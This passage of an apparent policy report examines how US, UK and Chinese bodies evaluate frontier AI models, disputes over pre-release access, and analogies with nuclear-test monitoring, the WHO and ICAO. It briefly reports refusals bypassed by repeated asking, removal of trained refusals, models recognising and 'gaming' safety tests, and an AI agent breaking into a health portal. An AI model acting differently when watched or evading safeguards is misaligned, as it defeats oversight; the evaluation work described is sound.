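The political criteria are the hardest to defend as measurement. CAISI's score counts how many of the Communist Party's talking points a model agrees with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so the result depends heavily on the language of the test. The same answer could pass China's compulsory content test and count against the model in the American one. These results may interest a company choosing a chatbot, but they don't measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Publishing them alongside hacking scores makes it easier for critics to dismiss both.

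CAISI has since addressed some of these complaints, though it did not present its changes as a reply. When it evaluated V4 Pro, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and explained how it had picked an American model for the cost comparison. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

The institute has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2. An institute that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would probably have left out the favourable results.

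Critics still dispute the overall trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It contrasted the widening gap CAISI reported with an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. UK AISI, looking only at hacking, found that the gap had narrowed. All three measurements could be right, because they used different tasks, models and periods.

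Chinese laboratories, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, also test foreign models, but with less access. CAISI could test the abilities of American models with their outer safeguards switched off. A Chinese laboratory that buys access as an ordinary customer has to get past those safeguards first, so it will tend to underestimate what the models can do. American open-weight models are an exception, since anyone can download them.

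### What outsiders miss

An institute that has a model's parameters can in some ways examine it more thoroughly than a closed American model. Researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind, for example, used Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 to study whether a model contains information that its answers conceal. They tried to extract information about politically censored subjects from the models, according to Colville's *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (2026).

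A tester who has a model's parameters can also remove its trained refusals, as an attacker would. CAISI did not do this with GLM-5.2, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Outsiders cannot test what a Chinese developer has not released. The British and American institutes have access to some American models before deployment, but not to Chinese ones. A developer may also use a more capable model internally for months. If that model helps its engineers write code or design the next model, outsiders will learn about it only from the company or from leaks.

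Some Chinese models never become open. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed before announcing that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" in July 2026, but ASPI points out that the phrase is a broad political slogan and doesn't necessarily refer to publishing models.

Testers can still use a closed model through the developer's online service if it is on sale. But this sends their questions to the developer's computers, where the company could read a hacking test meant to stay private. CAISI ran Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models on its own servers instead of using the companies' online services. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, foreign institutes would lose most of this evidence.

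Evaluators also can't tell from the parameters what a developer trained the model on. DeepSeek has said it collected data for its V3 model by crawling the web and did not deliberately include material generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that the company doesn't make clear which data it crawled itself and which came from existing public datasets. Evaluators need to know what was in the training data to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers. It would also help to know whether the developer removed dangerous biology papers.

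Developers' own safety results are often missing too. Z.ai, which signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul under its former name, Zhipu AI, reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI could confirm that it had set the model up correctly for science and mathematics by reproducing Z.ai's published scores, but it had nothing to compare its results with for dangerous abilities. One prompt published by Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent, and a developer that knows its model well may have similar tricks for hacking tasks.

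Testing from outside also gives the developer no chance to fix a flaw before release. V4 Pro sometimes refused the British hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. DeepSeek could have learned this before millions of people had access to the model. Now any fix will reach only those who download a new version.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which limits what any tester can learn, and this problem may be getting worse with Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research suggesting that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its test scenario was probably fictional.

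### Why a late finding costs more when the weights are public

If an institute finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the developer can add a filter, ban people who misuse the model or withdraw it. Every user gets the change at once. UK AISI points out that a developer loses these options permanently when it publishes the parameters, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

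Suppose 5,000 people a day download a new model, and an institute publishes a serious warning after 22 days, when there are already 110,000 copies. If one downloader in 10,000 wants to do harm, 11 such people have the model, and the developer can't get their copies back even if it deletes the model immediately. A warning one day before release could have kept the model from all of them. The same delay would also have been harmful with a closed model, but the developer could have stopped the harm when it acted.

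A late report is still useful to those defending computer networks. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable open ones. Mythos Preview brought a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and a gap of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. But the institute warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat that jump, and in July Kimi K3 was well short of Mythos Preview's level.

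### The consequences of China's absence

Doing without China's help has already delayed warnings about its models. CAISI's first DeepSeek report came about eight months after the company released R1, the oldest of the three models it evaluated. The delay fell to 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking and at least 22 for GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but cites a market value from 17 July, so it may have come out later. For Kimi K3 the delay was a week, and the institutes published four days before the parameters were due. This was possible only because Moonshot AI had chosen to release the model as an online service first.

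China's membership of the Network would not have fixed this automatically, since most members had no access to Mythos either. Earlier warnings would require Chinese developers' consent or an agreement between governments, which membership might make easier to obtain.

People also dispute what the findings mean, as reactions to the first DeepSeek report show. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from a Washington think tank, took the report as a sign that the United States was winning for now. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) included the reaction that it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models. Hartford saw the same figures as evidence of protectionism. A test that a Chinese laboratory had helped design and run would be harder for either side to dismiss or exaggerate, though it is only a prediction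 that this would calm the argument. The Decoder, a German outlet with no obvious stake in the outcome, had doubts about CAISI that a British partner might do more to settle than a Chinese one.

Chinese models are already spreading to other countries, but the spread of Chinese testing standards with them is only predicted so far. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Of the new models that people built from existing ones and published there in September 2025, 63 percent were based on Chinese models. Colville reports that 01.AI and DeepSeek have built a national AI model for Kazakhstan. China also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as a channel for international work on AI, and that organization could one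 day recommend its own tests.

A government that buys a Chinese model may ask the seller how to check it, and the seller would probably suggest something like China's own filing test, which focuses on content. But the government can just as easily download and use the British institute's free software. The risk of rival standards therefore depends partly on whether the Network offers non-members tests that work in their languages and with the models they use.

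The argument that China's progress leaves the United States no room for restraint is also already being made. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said America must not slow its AI development with excessive regulation. He was talking about how good Chinese models had become, and would probably have said the same if China had been a member of the Network. China's absence could add to this pressure, though that is a prediction. American officials who can't see how Chinese developers test unreleased models may assume the worst and hesitate to make their own companies wait.

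Outside testing can weaken that argument as well as strengthen it. Kimi K3 reached the top of a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, and the American lead seemed to have gone. A week later, a joint British and American test found it far behind the best American models at developing attacks, so at least in that field American developers had more time than the leaderboard suggested.

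## What happens when the United States, a member, holds back?

The United States helped found the Network and is still a member, but it did not take part in the members' latest joint exercise, in July 2025. In 2026, its government asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. In September 2026, UK AISI could test China's open-weight models without permission but had no access to Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, a company in an allied country.

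### The American record in the Network

The American institute was one of the three that ran the November 2024 pilot. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented roles of all ten members in the three published exercises. It found the United States missing only from the third, in which Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing of agents.

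Five months after that exercise, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026, NIST promised that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network and looked ahead to discussions at a summit in India. It also credited CAISI with founding the Network, although the institute had a different name and worked under a different president at the time. The US government would have little reason to claim that credit if it were preparing to leave.

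Rost (2026) is more pessimistic in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writing that the Network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and that its coordinating function is becoming nominal. The American absence in July 2025 fits this description, but "withdrew" implies that the United States had made a commitment and then decided to end it. The Network's mission statement does not oblige anyone to join a test, and Rost cites no date or announcement for the withdrawal.

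Rost also mentions that the United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign a statement at the Paris summit in February 2025. Their refusal is weak evidence about joint testing, since the United Kingdom went on to help lead the July exercise. CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026, outside the Network's exercises.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the United States stayed out of one of three exercises. Adan and colleagues count no published exercise after July 2025, so the country has had no obvious chance to return or to stay away again. Its absence may have been deliberate, or it may have had a more mundane cause, since the Commerce Department had reorganised the institute only a month earlier.

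The other nine members could run the exercise without the Americans, but they lost the team that had elicited the model's best performance on the pilot's reading test.

Kenya's position is almost the reverse of the United States'. Kenyan researchers built tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and helped analyze the hacking tests, but Adan and colleagues, who describe this work, found no record of Kenya running a model. They distinguish "design authority", deciding what to test and how, from "infrastructure authority", controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that a test needs. Kenya took part with little infrastructure authority, while the United States, whose companies build most of the models that the members most want to test, did not take part.

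Under one definition, an evaluator fully controls a resource only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will. By that definition, even UK AISI, with its large budget and staff, does not fully control its access to unreleased American models.

### How Washington tightened its control

American agreements with developers were voluntary at first. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave the US institute access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

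By May 2026 the US government had similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated those with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary process" in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before wider release. The order said this would not become a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

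That month the government also placed a mandatory export control order on Anthropic, and the company pulled its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, as Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. A Bloomberg story in Business Standard reports that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Neither account establishes whether the order interrupted testing by UK AISI.

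About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. Its executives said at a briefing that the voluntary process in the president's order did not exist yet, so the request followed no published procedure.

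In August, unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of early partners, while the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Officials were also completing a security review for new models. It would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), so open-weight models, including American ones, would fall outside it.

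### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners.

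UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* also quotes the letter as saying that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

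On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story on CNA. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

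The senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a serious reason when a model can find flaws in widely used software. Someone could steal or misuse the model from any organisation that holds it, so each additional holder adds risk, and defenders need time to fix the flaws it finds. Australian officials had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

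But British networks run much of the same software, so the British government could use the same argument to ask for early access. The argument also justifies delaying British access better than denying it. If UK AISI would find flaws that the American reviewers missed, keeping it out for long makes American systems less secure too.

The same official told Politico that the request applied because "they're American companies" and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra early, which seems to contradict this. Both could be true if the Americans had reviewed Astra first and then let OpenAI share it. Bloomberg, however, described the request as a change of policy.

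It is also unclear whether the request caused the exclusion from Mythos 5.1. LBC reported that it did, and Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to be complying. But the public reports don't date the request, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation. In early September, British officials had instead told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

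On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Google makes that model and was not one of the two companies in Politico's report. Narayan did not name all the models, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

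Narayan said that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access, without acknowledging that it had lost any. Bloomberg's account, published by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, calls the outcome a reversal. It adds that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

| Claim | Who supports it |
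|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when it launched | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter, both on the record |
| The White House asked for a US review first | Two unnamed sources in Washington and an unnamed British official |
| The purpose was to secure US systems | An unnamed senior US official |
| The White House dropped the request | Press reports, with no public confirmation from the White House in those reports |
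| UK AISI was testing new models on 12 October | Narayan, on the record, who named only Gemini 4 Argon |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, and neither Narayan's statement nor the reports of the reversal establish that UK AISI has since received that model.

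The evidence for OpenAI's models is better. On 1 December UK AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. The institute tested both models with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An ordinary customer could not simply switch those safeguards off, so OpenAI was probably cooperating. The institute planned to test other companies' models next, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. It is unclear from that article whether UK AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

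### Why a request was enough

UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so refusing it is much less risky than refusing the US government. The US government had shown in June that it could use export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market, and developers also wanted its approval for their partners. A company that expects an order may well comply with a request, making the order unnecessary.

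Developers that turn UK AISI away lose free expert testing, but they can get a similar service from CAISI or private evaluators, and they would lose more from a delayed launch. The developers' home country can therefore decide what other governments test, without signing an agreement with them on this or changing the Network's rules.

A British institute that has to wait its turn may also run out of time. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before release, as the June order proposed, and keeps to its launch date. The EU code's usual minimum of 20 working days is four weeks, or 28 days. To leave a partner that long, the American review would have to finish in

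30 − 28 = 2 days

If the review took three weeks, the partner would have nine days to test the model. If it took the whole period, the partner would receive the model on the day of release. Testing at the same time would avoid this delay, but it would also give the British the model before the Americans had secured their systems.

Rost identified part of this weakness before the dispute. He rated the British arrangement "failing" on the power to correct or stop a dangerous model, because developers could end their cooperation at any time, and noted that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. In September the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the company, the press and a letter to a committee. UK AISI could fix this by routinely publishing a list of major models it requested but did not receive, though it might hesitate to embarrass companies whose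 goodwill it needs.

The dispute changed less for the eight members other than the United States and the United Kingdom, because most of them had no early access to lose. But it made their main alternative, using British results for American models, less reliable, because Washington could delay those results too.

### Agreements with companies and governments

The April 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes did not prevent the September 2026 request, but the relationship behind the memorandum probably helped to reverse the request. An agreement of this kind works only while both governments want it to. According to The Indian Express, Narayan acknowledged this limit when he said that a country using other people's technology must be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

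A more useful agreement would settle in advance what happens when one side wants to go first. The United States could promise to finish its review within a set number of days and to share its findings with UK AISI in the meantime. UK AISI would then at least know which dangers CAISI had found. But it would be relying on an institute with a much smaller budget than its own, and it could not tell whether better testing would have found more.

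Agreements with several companies make an institute less likely to lose all its early access to models at once. UK AISI says it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It also kept its early access to GPT-6 Astra in the same month that it did not get Mythos 5.1. Such agreements offer little protection if the US government makes the same request of every American developer.

More money does not solve the problem either. In October the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute can use money to hire experts and build better simulated networks, but it still needs someone to give it the models. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost only $168.

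### Legal powers

The European Union can demand access to AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate a model when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating a serious risk across the Union. The Office can appoint independent experts and ask for access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

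A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

That gives a developer a reason to resist a request from Washington, which it does not have when the British institute asks.

The power has a large gap, however, because the Act covers models that a developer places on the European market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. The AI Office would probably have no right to test such a model, even if someone could use it to attack European networks. A developer facing both a European demand and a conflicting American export order could also avoid the conflict by keeping its model out of Europe. That would protect the EU's market, but the EU would not learn what the model can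 do.

Article 92 is also an investigative tool, and the AI Office needs grounds to use it. It does not give the office a routine early look at every new model. For that, the EU depends mainly on tests that developers run themselves and report under the code of practice.

Britain could pass its own law. Rost writes that a proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluations compulsory, but Parliament had not passed one by early 2026. Such a law would probably have the same gap as the EU's, and developers would give up less by staying out of the smaller British market. In his November 2026 statement, Prime Minister Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

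### Testing after release

An institute needs no agreement with Washington to test any model its staff can buy or download, and such tests still produce useful warnings. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. They could act on that advice whether or not the tests had taken place before release.

The institute would learn less as a customer than as a partner, though. Like the Chinese laboratories that test American models, it would have to get past a closed model's safeguards and might underestimate the model's abilities. Its warnings would come too late for the company to fix the model before release. The company's terms of use might also forbid the kinds of attack the institute needs to try.

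| Route | Closed model on sale in the tester's country | Closed model available only in the United States | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer | Works while the developer and Washington consent | Works while both consent | Not needed for access |
| EU legal powers | Can compel access in an investigation | Probably do not apply | Not needed for access |
| Testing after release | Works, usually with safeguards on | Does not work | Works fully |

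Partners are weakest in the middle column, and a government worried about hacking has the strongest reason to restrict the most capable models in the way that column describes. For those models, consent from both the developer and the US government is the only route that clearly works.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it do more research on ways to verify claims about AI and help British firms become trusted evaluators. UK AISI already has influence that the US government cannot easily withdraw, because several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use its free software, Inspect. Better tools would make every other test more useful, but UK AISI still could not test a model without access to it.

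Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries in November. Kenya or Australia could use it straight away to test open-weight models and models already on sale. For unreleased American models, the British could share only what the developers and Washington had let them learn.

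## What happened in other technical bodies when a great power stayed out?

The body that monitors nuclear tests has worked for decades without American or Chinese ratification of its treaty. The Soviet Union left the World Health Organization (WHO) within a year of the organization's founding, the rest of the Soviet bloc followed soon afterwards, and the United States left in 2026. The Soviet Union did not join the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) until 1970. All three bodies kept operating, but their losses differed greatly, depending on whether they could get what they needed without the absent government's consent.

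### Nuclear tests: monitoring without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that prepares for its entry into force, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty is not in force because all 44 named states with nuclear technology must ratify it, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The ninth, Russia, revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

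This rule lets any one of the 44 states block the treaty. Suppose each had a 97 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them did so would be

0.97⁴⁴ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four. If any 40 had been enough, the chance would have been about 99 percent. Real governments watch their rivals, so their decisions are not independent, and with only 35 of the 44 on board today even the looser rule would have failed. A treaty without a list of required states could have started among the willing.

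CTBTO is allowed to build its monitoring system before the treaty takes effect. It is formally only a preparatory commission, but it has nearly 300 staff and about $130 million a year. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record shock waves in the ground, some detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of June 2025, 301 stations were ready and 292 were certified, according to CTBTO (2025). Including laboratories, Kazakhstan's data centre KNDC puts the certified total at 307 of 337.

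The 300th facility in the CTBT's International Monitoring System was certified in 2019. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* warned that the remaining sites posed the hardest logistical and political problems, and the slow progress since then supports that warning.

The CTBTO's monitoring system has detected every nuclear test North Korea has declared, six between 2006 and 2017 according to the encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Within hours of a suspected explosion, the CTBTO tells the signatories its time, location, strength and depth. Radioactive traces may later show that it was nuclear. Counting tests still requires a shared definition. The CTBTO counts ten occasions since 1996 and the article counts sixteen tests, probably because India and Pakistan each set off several devices at nearly the same time.

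States can take part in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network without ratifying the treaty. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and they get the same raw and analysed data as every other signatory. The United States also builds stations, and the treaty's organization, the CTBTO, reported in April 2026 that an installation in Antarctica had brought the American share of the network close to completion.

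This generosity keeps the system working, but it also weakens the case for ratifying. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. A signatory that ratifies now would gain little new information and would take on new obligations, including inspections, once the treaty was in force.

The organisation's main limitation is that it cannot inspect suspected sites until the treaty is in force. Parties will then be able to request an inspection when the stations detect a possible explosion, and inspectors could look for evidence of what happened and who was responsible. The treaty also provides for an executive council of 51 members from different regions, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026).

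That gap has become more important. At the end of 2025, President Trump accused China and Russia of testing nuclear weapons and said he wanted the United States to respond with its own tests. Both countries say they have kept to their moratorium on testing. European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation* reports that Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, defended its ability to detect tests and hoped that China, Russia and the United States would ratify the treaty together. If they did, none of them would have to accept inspections before its rivals.

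### World health: keeping the seat open

The WHO officially came into being on 7 April 1948, according to the United Nations yearbook. In February 1949, the Soviet Union and its republics Ukraine and Belarus, which had separate seats, announced by telegram that they were leaving. They complained that the WHO's work on controlling disease and spreading medical knowledge was unsatisfactory, according to *Soviet Walks Out of the World Health Organisation of the United Nations*, a newspaper report from that month. Brock Chisholm, the Canadian who led the WHO, replied that a few months was too short a time to judge an organisation's work.

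The telegrams also objected to the cost of a swollen administration. But the three were due to pay only £87,500 of a £1,000,000 budget, and *Soviet Leaves U.N. Agency*, another report from 1949, says the Soviet Union had never paid its subscription. Historians have usually linked the departure to the growing Cold War because of its date. 노 (2024, in Korean) says they have not found the real reason.

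Other communist governments soon followed. Chisholm refused to accept the resignations, since the WHO's constitution had no provision for leaving. He called the absent countries "inactive" members and kept their seats open.

The WHO could keep working elsewhere, but it had no way to replace information from inside the Soviet bloc. For example, the World Influenza Centre, which it set up in London in 1948 with Britain's Medical Research Council, could study only the samples it received. If a government sent none, scientists might not learn of a new strain until travellers carried it across the border.

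Stalin died in 1953, and in July 1955 a Soviet delegate announced at the United Nations that his country would resume activity in the WHO. The press report *World Health Organisation* adds that he promised 2,000,000 roubles to the UN children's fund, so the return was probably part of a wider opening to international bodies. By 1956 every communist country except China and North Korea was back, according to Think Global Health's *The WHO could mend its U.S. breakup by playing the waiting game*, though 노 dates the Soviet return to 1957.

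The returning states had to pay only 5 percent of the fees they owed. If the three Soviet members had together owed £87,500 a year for seven years, they would have paid about £31,000 of a £612,500 bill. Members that had paid in full might well have thought this unfair, but a government deciding whether to return faced no large bill and did not have to apply again.

Chisholm's approach made the return easier but probably did not cause it. The return came only after the change in Moscow, although the same offer had been open for years. China and North Korea stayed away even after the others returned.

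The benefits came later, after the Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov proposed in 1958 that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union gave large amounts of vaccine to the campaign, American and Soviet experts worked on it together, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Smallpox suited cooperation between rivals unusually well, because both wanted to be rid of it and could help without revealing much.

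The United States has now left the World Health Organization (WHO) too. President Trump ordered the withdrawal and a halt to funding on 20 January 2025, and his administration announced on 22 January 2026 that the withdrawal was complete, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. The United States had also begun to withdraw in 2020, but President Biden reversed that in 2021. Respiratory Therapy's *US Withdraws from World Health Organization* reported that the government blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and political influence from member states.

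When the United States left the WHO, the organization lost American money, technical support and participation in its governance. The damage to its knowledge of disease is harder to measure than the loss of money, because nobody can count the warnings the United States would have sent if it had stayed.

The United States also may not have legally left the WHO, despite its announcement. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reported in May 2026 that the WHO's assembly was going to suspend American voting rights, which it can do only if it still counts the country as a member. The assembly also avoided a clear decision on Argentina's departure because members disagreed about whether it had the right to leave. Leaving a country's status unsettled resembles Chisholm's approach and could make it easier for a later American government to return.

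### Aviation: using the standards without joining

In 1944, the United States invited 53 governments to a conference in Chicago on the future of civil aviation. All but the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia accepted. The Soviet government objected to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which it considered hostile, and recalled its delegation, which was already on the way to Chicago. The other countries left a seat for the Soviet Union on the new organisation's interim council, according to ICAO's history of the conference.

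Airlines soon wanted to cross the Soviet Union, the largest country in the world, on the way to Asia, although some officials had thought its absence mattered little. Greymouth Evening Star's *Post-War Aviation* (1944) reported their view that the country lay off the main air routes and might lose by letting foreign aircraft fly over its territory.

The conference had confirmed that each state controls its own airspace, so countries had to negotiate routes with one another anyway. Kleve uses Norwegian archives in *Making Iron Curtain overflights legal* to show how fear of spying held up talks with the Soviet Union. In 1946 the Soviets offered Norway a route only as far as Klaipeda on the Baltic coast, where Soviet aircraft would take over. In return, they wanted to fly their own aircraft all the way to Oslo, and the talks collapsed.

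Sweden's airline flew passengers from Stockholm to Helsinki, and the Soviet airline Aeroflot flew them on to Moscow, so no Swedish aircraft had to enter Soviet airspace.

After Stalin's death, the Soviet Union made air agreements with Finland and Austria in 1955 and with Norway, Sweden and Denmark in March 1956. It signed one with Britain in December 1957, which took effect in March 1959, according to UK Parliament's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*. Kleve notes that the first agreements opened only Moscow, Leningrad and Riga to foreign routes. Each side also had to use aircraft of similar size, which let the side less willing to expand service hold back the other. If Aeroflot flew a 44-seater, the Scandinavians could not switch to an 80-seater.

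The US-Soviet agreement of November 1966, printed in full in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1972), shows how two rivals handled aviation safety when only one belonged to ICAO. In a clause that did not mention ICAO, each country agreed to recognise the other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them were at least as strict as mutually agreed standards "generally accepted in international civil air transportation".

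A supplementary agreement required Soviet aircraft to meet airworthiness requirements "specified by the United States", which it defined as ICAO's own standards, recommended practices and technical annexes. American aircraft had to meet Soviet requirements, which could be no stricter than the American ones. The Soviet Union therefore accepted ICAO's safety standards on this route four years before it became a member.

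The two countries also had to make their equipment work together. Pilots and controllers would speak English by radio. Each aircraft had to work with at least one of the other country's navigation and landing systems. Two Moscow airports offered both Soviet equipment and the landing system that American airports used. Each country's inspectors could check foreign aircraft at home. They could also examine the airports and maintenance facilities that their own airline used abroad, at agreed intervals.

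In 1967, after the agreement was signed, Soviet aircraft were still too noisy for American limits, lacked some necessary electronics and flew too fast for American holding patterns, according to JPB Transconsulting's *Pan Am Series*, an aviation blog. The blog also mentions rumours that the Soviets did not want to share technical data because their airliners resembled their bombers. A new aircraft, the Il-62, then made test flights to American airports.

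Aeroflot had begun flying to Montreal by the end of 1967 and extended the route to New York on 15 July 1968, according to the CIA's *Communist International Civil Air Activities in the Free World Since 1965*. The American airline Pan Am flew the route from New York. Harris describes in *Aeroflot and Pan Am* how the service made the two rivals business partners.

The Soviet Union finally deposited its documents to join ICAO on 15 October 1970 and became a member on 14 November. The United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971) records that it still objected to two parts of the founding convention, one on colonial territories and one that kept some states from joining. ICAO made Russian a working language in 1971, and Soviet specialists published more than 50 articles in its magazine within a few years.

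When the Soviet Union joined ICAO, Aeroflot had been flying to New York for two years, so membership required less change than it would have in 1944. Membership also gave the Soviet Union a say in writing standards it already had to meet abroad. That may have been a motive, but the dates alone do not prove it, and ICAO's history does not explain why the Soviet Union joined when it did.

Separate agreements covered only particular routes and partners, and each country had to negotiate its own. The Scandinavian airline, for example, could not use a corridor across Siberia until 1971. The corridor cut thirteen hours off the flight from Copenhagen to Tokyo, but it also came from a bilateral agreement, so joining ICAO does not seem to have opened it.

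### How far the comparisons hold for AI

| Task | What outsiders need from the power | Can they get it without consent? | What the power can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting nuclear tests | Signals from an explosion | Usually, from stations elsewhere | Data on its rivals |
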